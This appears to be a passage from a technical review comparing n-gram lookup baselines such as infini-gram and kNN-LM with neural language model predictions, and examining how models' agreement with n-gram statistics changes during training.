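The GPT-Neo and GPT-J results are the most informative because these models trained on almost everything in the table. If GPT-J's probabilities already made the best use of the table, giving the counts any weight would not improve them on average. The 12% improvement means that the counts contain useful information that GPT-J's predictions lack.

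Language models very likely go beyond n-gram lookup, because they are much smaller than the index it requires. The infini-gram index of GPT-J's training corpus takes up about 2.5 terabytes, while GPT-J's parameters take up about 13 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, roughly 190 times less. The model can store only a small part of the text word for word, so the rest of what it learns has to be more compact than a copy.

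A model that memorizes its whole training text does not necessarily predict new text better. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, trained a neural model on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia until it predicted every training token perfectly. They did this by leaving out dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and discourages memorization. The memorizing model did worse on new text, with a perplexity of 28.59 compared with 17.96 for the same design trained normally. Mixing the two lowered the normal model's perplexity by only 0.1. A model's failure to reproduce its whole corpus may therefore be part of why it predicts new text well.

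The gain can show that GPT-J does not use everything in the table, but not that the unused information is absent from its parameters. Mixing experiments measure only a model's output, and a model may store a detail that does not appear there.

### Why better predictions did not make better text

Liu and colleagues warn that their mixture is not ready to replace neural models for generating text. In preliminary experiments, the ∞-gram model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic.

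Mixing can improve perplexity while making generated text worse. Sampling a token from the mixture is equivalent to choosing one of the predictors at random and sampling from it. With λ = 0.3, three in ten tokens come from the table, including at positions where its estimate is bad. In a perplexity test, a bad estimate lowers one token's probability by at most 30%, and the next prediction still uses human-written text as context. When the mixture generates text, the bad token stays in the context for every later prediction.

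*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined this problem in kNN-LM, which mixes a neural model with lookup of similar contexts rather than identical ones. Mixing raised the probability of only 42% of the tokens, but those gains were large enough to outweigh many small losses and lower perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. As the generated text grew longer, the lookup component's uncertainty rose faster than the neural model's, perhaps because machine-written text resembles the stored text less and less.

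Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the plain neural model's continuation 51% of the time and the mixture's 49%, which is essentially no difference. Liu and colleagues describe greater harm from the ∞-gram model but reported no measurements of it.

### Looking up similar contexts

An exact match can fail because of one changed word. The kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues avoids this by comparing contexts as vectors (lists of numbers) taken from inside a trained neural model. They first ran the model over a corpus and stored, for every position, the vector of the context and the token that came next. To make a prediction, the program computes a vector q for the prompt and finds the k stored vectors closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024. Each of these neighbours counts towards its own next token, and closer ones count more:

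P_kNN(w | prompt) = Σ exp(−d_i) over neighbours followed by w / Σ exp(−d_i) over all neighbours

where d_i is the squared distance between q and neighbour i. Suppose there are three neighbours. The closest, at a squared distance of 1, precedes "fish", and two others at 2 precede "fish" and "meat". Their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so "fish" gets a probability of 0.79. The program then mixes P_kNN with the neural model's probabilities by the same weighted average as before.

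On WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, this reduced test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. All the stored contexts came from the neural model's own training text, so the gain did not come from extra data. One success was a passage about Anzac Day, when people "gather at memorials in both nations, as well as Turkey, to" honour the dead. The training text had an almost identical sentence, with "and indeed in Turkey" in place of "as well as Turkey". The neural model gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, and the neighbours gave it 0.995. Exact matching with the training sentence could have used only "Turkey, to" as context, because the words just before that differ.

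The drawback is storage. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) calculated that the uncompressed vectors for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia would take up 15 terabytes. An infini-gram index of the same text would need about 28 gigabytes.

Two comparisons between kNN-LM and n-gram lookup gave opposite results, probably because of corpus size. On WikiText-103, where both methods used the same 103 million tokens, mixing in a conventional n-gram model lowered validation perplexity by about 0.2, while kNN-LM lowered it by 1.9.

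The other comparison comes from *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023), which describes models trained only on text with few legal restrictions, such as court records and openly licensed code. The models could retrieve copyrighted text from a separate store but were not trained on it, so that owners could later withdraw their work. The version trained on public-domain text and openly licensed software had an average perplexity of 19.0 on eight kinds of mostly unfamiliar text, compared with 11.3 for a similarly sized Pythia model trained on the Pile. Adding kNN-LM reduced SILO's perplexity to 12.0, closing 91% of the gap. Pasting a retrieved passage into the prompt instead closed only 27%.

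Liu and colleagues then combined the ∞-gram model with SILO. On Wikipedia text, this lowered perplexity from about 20 to 11.8, compared with 14.5 for kNN-LM. On abstracts of medical research grants, perplexity was 12.4 with the ∞-gram model and 15.0 with kNN-LM. But the ∞-gram model had 360 billion tokens to search, while the kNN-LM stores had at most 1.2 billion. With equal amounts of text, kNN-LM's vector matching did better; the ∞-gram model had the lower perplexity here because exact matching is practical on far more text.

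### Is similarity search still lookup?

A lookup baseline is meant to measure how well stored text alone can predict the next token. kNN-LM looks up stored contexts, but it relies on a neural network trained on next-token prediction to decide which of them are similar. Its correct predictions may therefore depend partly on the network's own generalization, which a lookup baseline is meant to exclude.

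The WikiText-103 result supports this objection, since the n-gram model had access to the same text and gained only a tenth as much. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found more direct evidence. They replaced the stored contexts with a small trained output layer that read the same internal vector kNN-LM uses for its search. Their neural model had a perplexity of 21.75 alone, 20.35 with the extra layer and 19.10 with kNN-LM. They conclude that about 55% of kNN-LM's gain is available without retrieval.

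This is also relevant to GPT-J. If a second reading of a network's internal state can improve its predictions, then that state contains some of the information the model appears to lack, and the usual output layer does not fully use it.

The stored text still seems to matter for the rest. Xu, Alon and Neubig found that perplexity got steadily worse as they deleted more of the store. But a fast approximate search gave lower perplexity (19.17) than an exact search for the nearest neighbours (19.74). They suspect that the imprecision prevents overfitting. Whatever the reason, this result makes the method an awkward standard for pure lookup.

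Min and colleagues showed more precisely what the neural network contributes to lookup in kNN-LM. SILO measured the similarity between emails or news articles with its own network, which had been trained mainly on code and legal text. Replacing that network with Pythia's for this step only improved the results slightly, while replacing the neural model in the other half of the mixture helped much more. So the network needs little familiarity with a kind of text to find useful neighbours in it, and the specific facts and phrases must come largely from the store. The network contributes a general ability to tell which contexts are likely to have similar continuations, a form of generalization that an n-gram table lacks.

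Later work makes lookup even harder to separate from the neural model. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a compact network to produce kNN-LM's retrieval probabilities directly. This removes the need for kNN-LM's store, which takes up nearly 500 gigabytes for a small GPT-2 on WikiText-103. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) also uses the closeness of context vectors, but to smooth next-token probabilities between similar contexts. Both methods are ways to build a better predictor and don't give a cleaner measurement of what lookup can do.

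### RETRO and the text it could copy

RETRO, a model from DeepMind, uses similarity search differently. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and, after each one, searches a database for passages with similar vectors. The neural network takes these passages and their continuations as input when it predicts the next chunk. The full database had about 1.8 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues report that a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters beat models with 178 billion and 280 billion on most of the Pile's test sets.

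A model that can read its training text during a test can do well by copying from it, so Borgeaud and colleagues scored each test chunk by its overlap with that text. They retrieved the ten most similar training passages and found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. The score is the length of this run divided by the length of the chunk, so a 64-token chunk that shares a run of 16 tokens scores 0.25. They then measured performance only on chunks that scored below a limit, which they lowered step by step. The same procedure works for models without retrieval.

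RETRO benefited more from overlap than ordinary models did, but it also outperformed them at an overlap limit of 0.125, where a chunk shares no more than about 8 consecutive tokens with its neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues took this as a sign that RETRO could both copy retrieved text and generalize from it.

Their WikiText-103 results show why such scoring is necessary. Perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with retrieval from Wikipedia and 3.92 with retrieval from the full database. They deleted near-copies of test documents and removed the benchmark's test articles from their Wikipedia data, but they attribute the 3.92 partly to overlapping text that remained elsewhere.

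Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, questioned whether a limit of 8 tokens rules out copying. A 64-token chunk could consist of nine copied runs of 7 tokens and one new token, and still pass. They built a smaller version of RETRO and measured each token's overlap as the number of consecutive tokens, ending with that token, that also appeared in a retrieved passage. Nearly all of the benefit of retrieval came from tokens with some overlap. On tokens with none, retrieval made predictions slightly worse overall.

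If copying explains the benefit of retrieval, searching for shared words should work at least as well as searching for similar meaning. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Their RETRO model had a perplexity of 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with meaning-based search and 8.95 with BM25.

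The objection about borrowed generalization is therefore weaker for RETRO's search than for kNN-LM's, since BM25, which uses no neural network, found more useful passages. These were small reimplementations, with about 52 billion tokens of text, so the result might differ at full scale. Even with BM25, RETRO would not be a pure lookup baseline, because a neural network still has to work out which words in the retrieved passages to reuse and where. When only one token overlaps, choosing it from a passage of 128 tokens may take a good deal of generalization.

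### Looking for matches in the prompt

The ∞-gram model looks for matches only in the corpus, not earlier in the prompt. If an article introduces an obscure person on its first line, the name may be missing from the corpus, but the rest of the article will probably repeat it. Neural models predict such repetitions with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current words in the prompt and predict what came next.

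Kim and colleagues built a substitute for an induction head and combined it with the ∞-gram model. Their program, Induction-Gram, looks for the longest exact match in the corpus and the longest in the prompt. It uses the longer of the two if its effective n is above 9, and uses the one from the prompt if they tie. If neither has an effective n above 9, it searches the prompt for passages similar to the last few tokens. The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct on three kinds of text. BabyLM is a small corpus meant to resemble the language that children encounter, and FineWeb consists of web pages.

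| Method | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches in the prompt | 37.0% | 19.6% | 32.6% |
| Similar passages in the prompt | 42.7% | 28.3% | 38.5% |
| ∞-gram model, 383 billion tokens of the Pile | 33.5% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Induction-Gram, same corpus | 49.4% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 62.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

On the Pile, exact matching within a prompt of at most 1,024 tokens achieved two-thirds of the accuracy of a search through 383 billion tokens, and it did better than that search on BabyLM. The method is pure lookup, with no neural network and no training. A baseline that leaves out the prompt overstates a neural model's advantage, because some of that advantage comes from repeating earlier words.

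To search for similar passages, Kim and colleagues defined two contexts as similar if a large language model would predict similar next tokens after them, and trained a small neural network to estimate this. The objection to kNN-LM applies most clearly here, because similarity is defined by a neural model's predictions. The 6 to 9 points that this search adds to exact matching in the prompt therefore can't count as lookup.

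The results in the BabyLM column also depend heavily on the corpus. An ∞-gram model built from 19 million tokens of BabyLM text predicted 39.0% of the test tokens, compared with 33.5% for one built from a corpus 20,000 times as large. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a reference corpus restricted to the test text's domain worked about as well as all of the Pile. A huge corpus may therefore give weak results simply because it contains little text similar to the test text.

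## Describing a model's predictions with n-gram rules

The comparisons in the previous section scored lookup against text that people wrote. Researchers can also measure how often n-gram counts lead to the same token that a model predicts, whether or not the model is right. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) did this for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. On the stories, the top prediction of the closest n-gram rule matched the model's for 78% of tokens. Nguyen picked the closest rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction, so this figure doesn't show how often a rule chosen in advance would match.

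### Rules that keep, drop or blank out tokens

Unlike the ∞-gram model, Nguyen's rules can skip tokens. For each of the last few tokens, a rule either keeps the token, drops it as if it had never been there, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any single token. This turns the context into a pattern, and the estimate is the usual division:

P_rule(w | context) = count(pattern + w) / count(pattern + any token)

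The three options loosely imitate attention, which transformers (the neural networks behind most large language models) use to give some earlier tokens more weight than others. A kept token represents one the model uses, and a dropped token represents one it ignores. A wildcard represents a token whose exact identity hardly matters. For example, much the same words may follow "the tired dog" and "the brown dog".

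The five-sentence corpus from the first section does not contain "a dog". Here are the rules for continuing it:

| Rule | Pattern | What follows it in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both tokens | a dog | nothing, since the pattern never occurs |
| Drop "a" | dog | sat 1, ate 1 |
| Drop "dog" | a | cat 1 |
| Replace "dog" with a wildcard | a (any token) | ate 1 |
| Drop both | (empty) | every token, most often "the" (9 of 33) |

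Dropping "dog" makes the rule count the words that come right after "a", so it predicts "cat", which makes no sense after "a dog". A wildcard keeps the position of "dog" but accepts any word there, so the rule matches "a cat" and predicts "ate". Other combinations repeat one of these five. For example, replacing "a" with a wildcard gives the same counts as dropping it.

Nguyen then calculated the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and those of every rule, and kept the rule with the smallest distance. Suppose a model gives "ate" 0.7 and "sat" 0.3 after "a dog". The rule that keeps only "dog" gives each of them 0.5, so its distance is 0.2. The wildcard rule gives "ate" a probability of 1, for a distance of 0.3. The first of these is closer, even though the wildcard rule has the same clear first choice as the model and the closer rule has a tie. (Nguyen counts a tie like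 this as half an agreement.)

### Agreement on held-out stories

The main experiment used TinyStories, a corpus of about 480 million tokens. Eldan and Li (2023) created it by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in language that a small child could follow. Because the models repeated themselves, they included a randomly chosen verb, noun and adjective in each request. The stories are still formulaic, and Nguyen found that 59% of those in the training set begin with "Once upon a".

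Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on these stories, built the rules from the same text, and tested on 100 stories the model had not seen, about 22,000 tokens. The rules could use up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen repeated the procedure for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia and about 20,000 test tokens.

| Rules to choose from | Number of rules | Agreement, TinyStories | Average distance, TinyStories | Agreement, Wikipedia |
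|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | 1 | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% |
| Best suffix rule | 8 | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% |
| Keep or drop each token | 128 | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% |
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 378 (see below) | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% |

The backoff rule is the ∞-gram model limited to seven tokens, so it involves no choice of length. The suffix rules use the last zero to seven tokens without gaps, and the analysis uses the length whose estimate is closest to the model's prediction.

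Nguyen gives the size of the full set as 378, but the definition seems to produce 610 rules. Nguyen counts 233 rules that reach back up to six tokens, and another 377 reach back exactly seven. The lower total does not affect the agreement figures, but it understates how many rules the procedure could choose from.

Nguyen also tried choosing the rule that minimized the largest difference in any single token's probability, instead of the total variation distance. This raised agreement to 78.9% on TinyStories and 67.7% on Wikipedia, which are rounded to 79% and 68% in the paper's abstract.

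A rule can agree with the model even when both are wrong. In one held-out story, the model and the closest rule both predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word was "climb". The rule matched a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to".

Agreement with the closest rule barely changed with model size. Nguyen trained models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters for one pass through TinyStories. Their accuracy on the actual text rose from 63.2% to 65.9% and 66.9%, but their agreement with the closest rule was 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.2%. On Wikipedia, accuracy rose by about five points and agreement by only about one. We might expect agreement to fall if larger models went steadily further beyond n-gram rules, and it didn't. But the largest model is only about nine times the size of the smallest, and all three are tiny by current standards.

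### What the 78% leaves open

Nguyen calls 78% "perhaps a remarkably high figure", since the 160-million-parameter model predicted only 69.6% of the actual tokens. I would not read much into that comparison alone, because the two figures have different maximum achievable values.

The stories can continue in several reasonable ways, so no predictor could get every token right. A perfect description of the model would still match the model's predictions every time.

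The bigger difficulty is the choice of rule. In the toy example, the top predictions of the five rules for "a dog" are "sat", "ate", "cat" and "the". If a model gave "ate" a probability of 90%, the closest rule would be the wildcard rule. If it gave that probability to "cat", the closest would be the rule that drops "dog", and for "the" it would be the rule that drops both tokens. These three models would predict different tokens, yet each would agree with its closest rule.

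Adding rules raises the chance that at least one matches the model's prediction by luck. If each of k independent rules had a probability p of matching by luck, at least one would match with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten rules and a 5% chance each, that is about 40%. Nguyen's rules overlap heavily, so hundreds of them provide far fewer independent chances of a match, though the equivalent number of independent rules is unknown.

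On Wikipedia, agreement with the fixed backoff rule stayed at 43.9% as the context grew from four to seven tokens. Over the same range, agreement with the best rule from the full set rose from 54.4% to 65.0%, while the number of rules grew from 34 to 610. The model may use distant tokens in ways that only patterns with gaps can capture. But having more rules to choose from could also produce much of the rise, even if the model doesn't use distant tokens in this way.

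Some of the chosen rules are based on very little text. After "and hills. One day" in a held-out story, the closest suffix rule used a six-token context that occurs once in the corpus. A comma follows ". One day" in at least 84% of its hundreds of thousands of occurrences, which is much stronger evidence for a comma. But a context that occurs once gives its only continuation a probability of 1, which can be closer to a confident model's prediction than a well-supported 0.84 or 0.9.

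Nguyen acknowledges in an appendix that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting that token with certainty, would always reach 100% agreement, but argues that such crude rules would be far from the model's probabilities. When a model is split evenly between two tokens, a rule that assigns all the probability to one of them is at a distance of 0.5. The average distance for the real rules fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven.

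This rules out the extreme case but doesn't measure the effect of choosing the closest rule. Each larger set contains all the rules in the smaller ones, so the smallest distance can only fall or stay the same as the set grows, even if the added rules are useless. Where the model is confident, a rule based on a single occurrence can also come very close to the model's prediction by luck. The backoff rule is better evidence because it involves no choice. Its distance also fell, though only to 0.466.

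### Controls for choosing afterwards

A control would repeat the whole procedure where no real connection exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls throughout research on how neural networks work. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because their analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper gives a similar example in which a simple classifier, using the internal activity of an older language model called BERT, told positive film reviews from negative ones much more accurately than guessing would. But the classifier did not do significantly better at any layer than it did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

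A model with random weights would be a weak control for Nguyen's study, because it spreads its probability almost evenly and its first choice is arbitrary. A better control would be to build the rules from the context at one position, then choose the rule closest to the trained model's prediction at an unrelated position in another story. Any agreement would come from having many rules to choose from, or from tokens that are common everywhere, such as full stops. This would probably still understate how much agreement comes from having many rules, because rules built from the right context tend to suggest plausible continuations and so cover the model's likely choices better.

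In a stricter test, a program would choose the rule from the context and the counts, without using the model's prediction. Researchers could tune the program on some stories and score it on others. The paper and its appendices include no such test, and no control with shuffled or random data.

Such a program could score at least 56.7%, because it could use backoff every time. How much of the remaining 21 points it would gain is unknown. Research on a similar problem, choosing which of several language models should answer a question, suggests caution. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods that choose before seeing any answers, and all of them fell far short of the best choice in hindsight. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that a high hindsight score proves that the right answer was available, but not that any method could have picked it out in advance. It also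 notes that a better method may still exist even if all the methods researchers have tried fail.

Hindsight scores can also include luck. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calculated how much two small models would gain on science problems if each problem used the number of sampled answers that had worked best for it. The gain for a Qwen model appeared to be 14 points, but was more likely 10 to 12 after correcting for using the same samples to choose that number and to score it.

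### Describing and explaining

Nguyen claims only to describe the model's predictions. The paper defines a description as a rule that approximates a prediction after the fact. An explanation would give reasons for the prediction and make it possible to predict in advance when and why a particular rule applies. Nguyen separates the form of a prediction from how its rule is selected, and hoped to find simple forms even if the selection process remained unknown.

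Most of the model's ability could lie in that hidden part. Deciding which earlier words matter is a large part of understanding a sentence, and Nguyen's procedure uses the model to make that decision. The same objection applied to kNN-LM's neural similarity search, but it is stronger here because the procedure uses the prediction it is meant to match. The 78% therefore cannot serve as a lookup baseline, since only the backoff figure comes from stored text alone.

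The other 22% doesn't measure what lies beyond n-gram rules either, because another rule in the set may share the model's first choice even when the closest one does not, as in the toy example. But some disagreements do have a clear source outside the corpus counts. When Roxy's name came up again later in the story, the model completed "R" correctly, while the closest suffix rule completed it as "Remy". The model could use the earlier part of the story, which was not in the rule's context.

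In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) came closer to an explanation by deriving rules from the internals of a model, GPT-2 small. They studied features, which are recurring patterns of activity in the model's attention layers. Under one kind of rule, a feature becomes more active when two tokens appear in order with anything in between, such as "If" and later "then". Another kind describes when a feature is suppressed. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Nguyen's procedure cannot combine evidence for and against a token because it picks one pattern at a time.

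Friedman and colleagues selected rules using one set of examples, then used those rules to predict whether features would be active in another set. About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most features well, although they worked less well in later layers. Because the researchers fixed the rules beforehand, their predictions could fail in a way that Nguyen's matches could not. The test was fairly easy, though, because the rules had to distinguish a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was inactive. It also covered the model's internal features rather than its choice of the next token.

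### Predictions that vary between training runs

Nguyen next asked which predictions come closest to a rule. They might be the predictions for common contexts, since a model has had many chances to learn what follows them. To test this, Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders and took about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training text, ranging from very rare to very common.

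For the most common contexts, the models' probabilities were close to those computed from the corpus counts. Among rarer contexts, frequency was a poor predictor of how close they were. When a context occurred only once, the models sometimes gave its single continuation in the corpus nearly all the probability and sometimes almost none.

Agreement among the five models was a better guide to whether a rule would fit their predictions. Nguyen measured agreement as the average total variation distance between pairs of models' predictions. When this distance was small, some suffix rule was usually close to all five models' predictions, even if the full context was rare. The models often behaved as if they had backed off to a shorter context. Nguyen found a similar pattern on Wikipedia.

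Part of this relationship follows from the triangle inequality. The total variation distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances to any rule, so if the five models differ by 0.6 on average, no single rule can be closer to them than 0.3 on average. The new finding is that when the models agree with one another, some suffix rule is usually close to them too, which the triangle inequality does not guarantee.

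Easy predictions may explain much of the link between models agreeing with one another and agreeing with a rule. After "Once upon a", any trained model and any sensible n-gram table will predict "time". *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared separately trained Pythia models and found particularly strong agreement on tokens that were very easy for the finished models to predict. Predictions also varied less between models for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. Nguyen compared the distance to the closest rule with frequency and with variation between models, but did not separate out easy predictions.

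The finding still matters for measuring what models do beyond lookup, because a prediction that differs from every n-gram rule may be noise if another training run would have changed it. Only differences from the rules that several runs share are good candidates for something the models learned from the text that the rules don't capture.

In a smaller experiment, Nguyen trained a model that could see only one token of context, so the best it could do was learn the 2-gram table. Its predictions were much closer to that table than those of an ordinary model given a single token, partly because ordinary models seldom see a token without the words before it. After rare tokens, however, the one-token model's predictions still differed noticeably from the table. The model had only that one token to use, so these errors cannot reflect anything more sophisticated than the table. A model can therefore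 depart from the counts simply because it has not learned them well.

### From short contexts to longer ones

Nguyen also tracked the distance to the closest rule during training. At first the model's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) notes that correlation studies have found a similar order. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that training nearly stalls at solutions based on shorter n-grams.

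Choosing the rule afterwards is less of a problem here because the number of rules of each maximum length stays the same throughout training, so a change in the number of rules cannot explain why the distance to the short rules fell and then rose. Choosing afterwards could still affect the size of the changes, since a model that becomes more confident is easier to match with rules based on one or two occurrences.

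During training, the closest rule also became better at predicting the actual next token, which Nguyen takes as a sign that rule selection improves. But the model's prediction determines which rule is closest, so as the model becomes more accurate, the closest rule would tend to become more accurate too, even if the model does nothing resembling rule selection.

### Detecting overfitting without held-out text

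A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Developers usually detect this by tracking the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text held out of training. Nguyen proposed a test that needs only the training text.

To produce overfitting, Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes. With full contexts, its loss on the training stories kept falling while its loss on new stories began to rise. Nguyen then showed the model only the last few tokens before each prediction, at most seven. With two or more tokens, the losses on training and new stories stayed close, and eventually both rose.

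Short contexts work this way because they are not specific to one story. A model that has memorized a story can use the full context to recall what comes next, but "loved to" occurs in many stories. Nguyen interprets this to mean that the overfitting model uses its capacity to memorize long contexts and gets worse at using short ones. The proposed test is to measure the loss on short pieces of training text and stop training when that loss begins to rise.

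The test takes little compute and would be useful to developers who want to train on all the text they have, but the evidence for it comes from one model trained on one corpus. The loss on short contexts might also rise without overfitting, because models rarely see such contexts in training and may come to depend on longer ones as they improve. Running the test on models that are not overfitting would show whether it gives false alarms.

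Even an accurate warning of overfitting would not always be a reason to stop training. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a conventional one-billion-parameter language model trained 64 times on the same 1.5 billion tokens of text. Its loss on held-out text began to rise, but the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers on test questions kept widening. One plausible explanation in the paper is that repeated training made the model overconfident about certain passages, which raises the loss sharply wherever it is wrong. Nguyen's test is a substitute for held-out loss, so it would share this weakness.

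## How the match with n-gram statistics changes during training

The predictions of Nguyen's small models moved closer to those of short n-gram rules early in training and further from them later. Other researchers have found a similar pattern in larger models. The broadest of their studies reports that three simple statistics explain up to 98% of the variance in models' predictions, but that figure comes from very early in training.

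### From single words to five-word phrases

For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models on web text, each with 124 million parameters. At each training step, the program processed a batch of about 33,000 tokens and then adjusted the parameters. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, a model could continue "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life".

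The models' predictions were closest to plain token frequencies (a 1-gram table) at around step 1,000. They then came closest to 2-grams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams, in that order. The five models became slightly less similar to one another until they approached the 5-gram stage, and then grew more similar for the rest of training. This suggests that much of what they learned after that stage was probably common to all five.

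*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), tested whether this sequence holds more widely, using 1,418 saved copies of models from 81 training runs. Most are Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The others are two sizes of GPT-2 and 18 small models that the researchers trained, six each with the transformer, Mamba and RWKV designs. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at the earlier tokens as a transformer does.

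The main test used about 78,000 words, each from a different web sentence that appeared in neither training corpus. For each word, the researchers compared the model's probability with n-gram probabilities from that model's own corpus. They used infini-gram for the counts and stupid backoff for missing phrases. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of log probabilities, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line and is 1 for a perfect fit. On a log scale, a drop from 10% to 1% counts as much as a drop from 1% to 0.1%.

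In all the designs, the correlation with 1-grams peaked first, then the correlation with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. By the end of training, small models matched 5-grams about as well as large ones did, but matched shorter n-grams more closely. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) reports that in fully trained Pythia models, the correlation with 2-gram predictions was 0.74 at 70 million parameters, 0.69 at 160 million, 0.65 at 410 million and 0.63 at 1 billion.

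Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that next-token prediction itself may cause any model to go through these stages. The evidence for this is weaker outside transformers, because their Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

### Where the 98% comes from

The 98% comes from a linear regression, which predicts the model's log-probability for each word from three other numbers:

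log P_model = a + b₁ × log P_1-gram + b₂ × log P_5-gram + b₃ × similarity

Similarity here compares a vector for the word with the average vector of the words before it, so "pilot" would tend to score higher in a sentence about airports. For each saved copy of a model, the regression finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that give the smallest squared errors. The share of variance explained, called R², is

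R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the model's log-probabilities)

The regression fit held-out words almost as well, so this result avoids the main weakness of Nguyen's 78%, which is that the rules were chosen in hindsight.

But the peak R² varied by model, from 0.86 to 0.98, and came when word frequency had its strongest influence on predictions. The paper's text doesn't specify which model reached 0.98 or at which step. In a separate experiment described below, Pythia models matched token frequencies most closely between steps 64 and 256 of 143,000, within the first 0.2% of training. A model at this stage has learned little except which words are common. When Chang and colleagues' models were closest to token frequencies, one was still producing text like "of the first of the world".

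After the peak, R² fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters, and stayed at 0.5 or above even in the largest ones. The three statistics therefore explain at least half of the variance for a fully trained large model, but the 98% figure does not apply to it.

A regression that explains half of the variance still makes large errors. Suppose a model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits, where one bit is a factor of two. With an R² of 0.98, the regression's typical error is 0.57 bits, so its probability estimate is off by a factor of about 1.5. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 2.8 bits, a factor of about 7.

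The choice of test words probably helped the three statistics. The researchers excluded words that any of the models' tokenizers would split, and sentences with capital letters after the first word, which removed most names. The models were also given only the earlier part of each word's sentence as context, so they could not use previous paragraphs.

R² is also a poor measure of how far a model goes beyond lookup. The similarity score uses word vectors that another program learned, so part of what the regression explains does not come from n-gram counts. The regression also uses nothing longer than 5-grams, but Liu and colleagues found a median effective n of 7 on the Pile, so longer matches could explain some of the remaining variance.

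### Two good predictors of the same text

A high correlation doesn't show that a model uses n-gram counts, because any two good predictors of the same text must agree to some extent. Suppose a model's log-probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 with the true log-probabilities of the words, and an n-gram table's have a correlation of 0.8. If their errors are unrelated, the model and the table have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. The table then "explains" 52% of the variance in the model's predictions, even though the model doesn't use it. The correlation can't be lower than about 0.46, however their errors are related.

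One of the study's own checks strengthens this objection. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen repeated the regressions with n-grams from the other corpus, which the model had not trained on, and the fit hardly changed. This means the regression mostly measures regularities of English that both corpora share, so it can't show whether a model depends on particular passages in its own training text.

The rise and fall of the correlations is harder to explain this way. If a model got better at predicting text and its errors were always unrelated to those of the n-gram tables, its correlation with every table would keep rising. A fall means that the model had earlier shared some of a table's errors. A model can share those errors without storing counts as infini-gram does. Training would bring any network that uses only the last token close to the 2-gram table, as it did with Nguyen's one-token model.

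Belrose, Pope and colleagues had already run an experiment that largely avoids the objection in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They generated text from 1-gram and 2-gram tables of the Pile and measured the loss of Pythia models on it. In the 2-gram text, neighbouring tokens fit together but the whole is nonsense. The best possible predictor of this text is the table that generated it, so being good at predicting real English doesn't help. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the table's measures how far the model's probabilities are from the table's.

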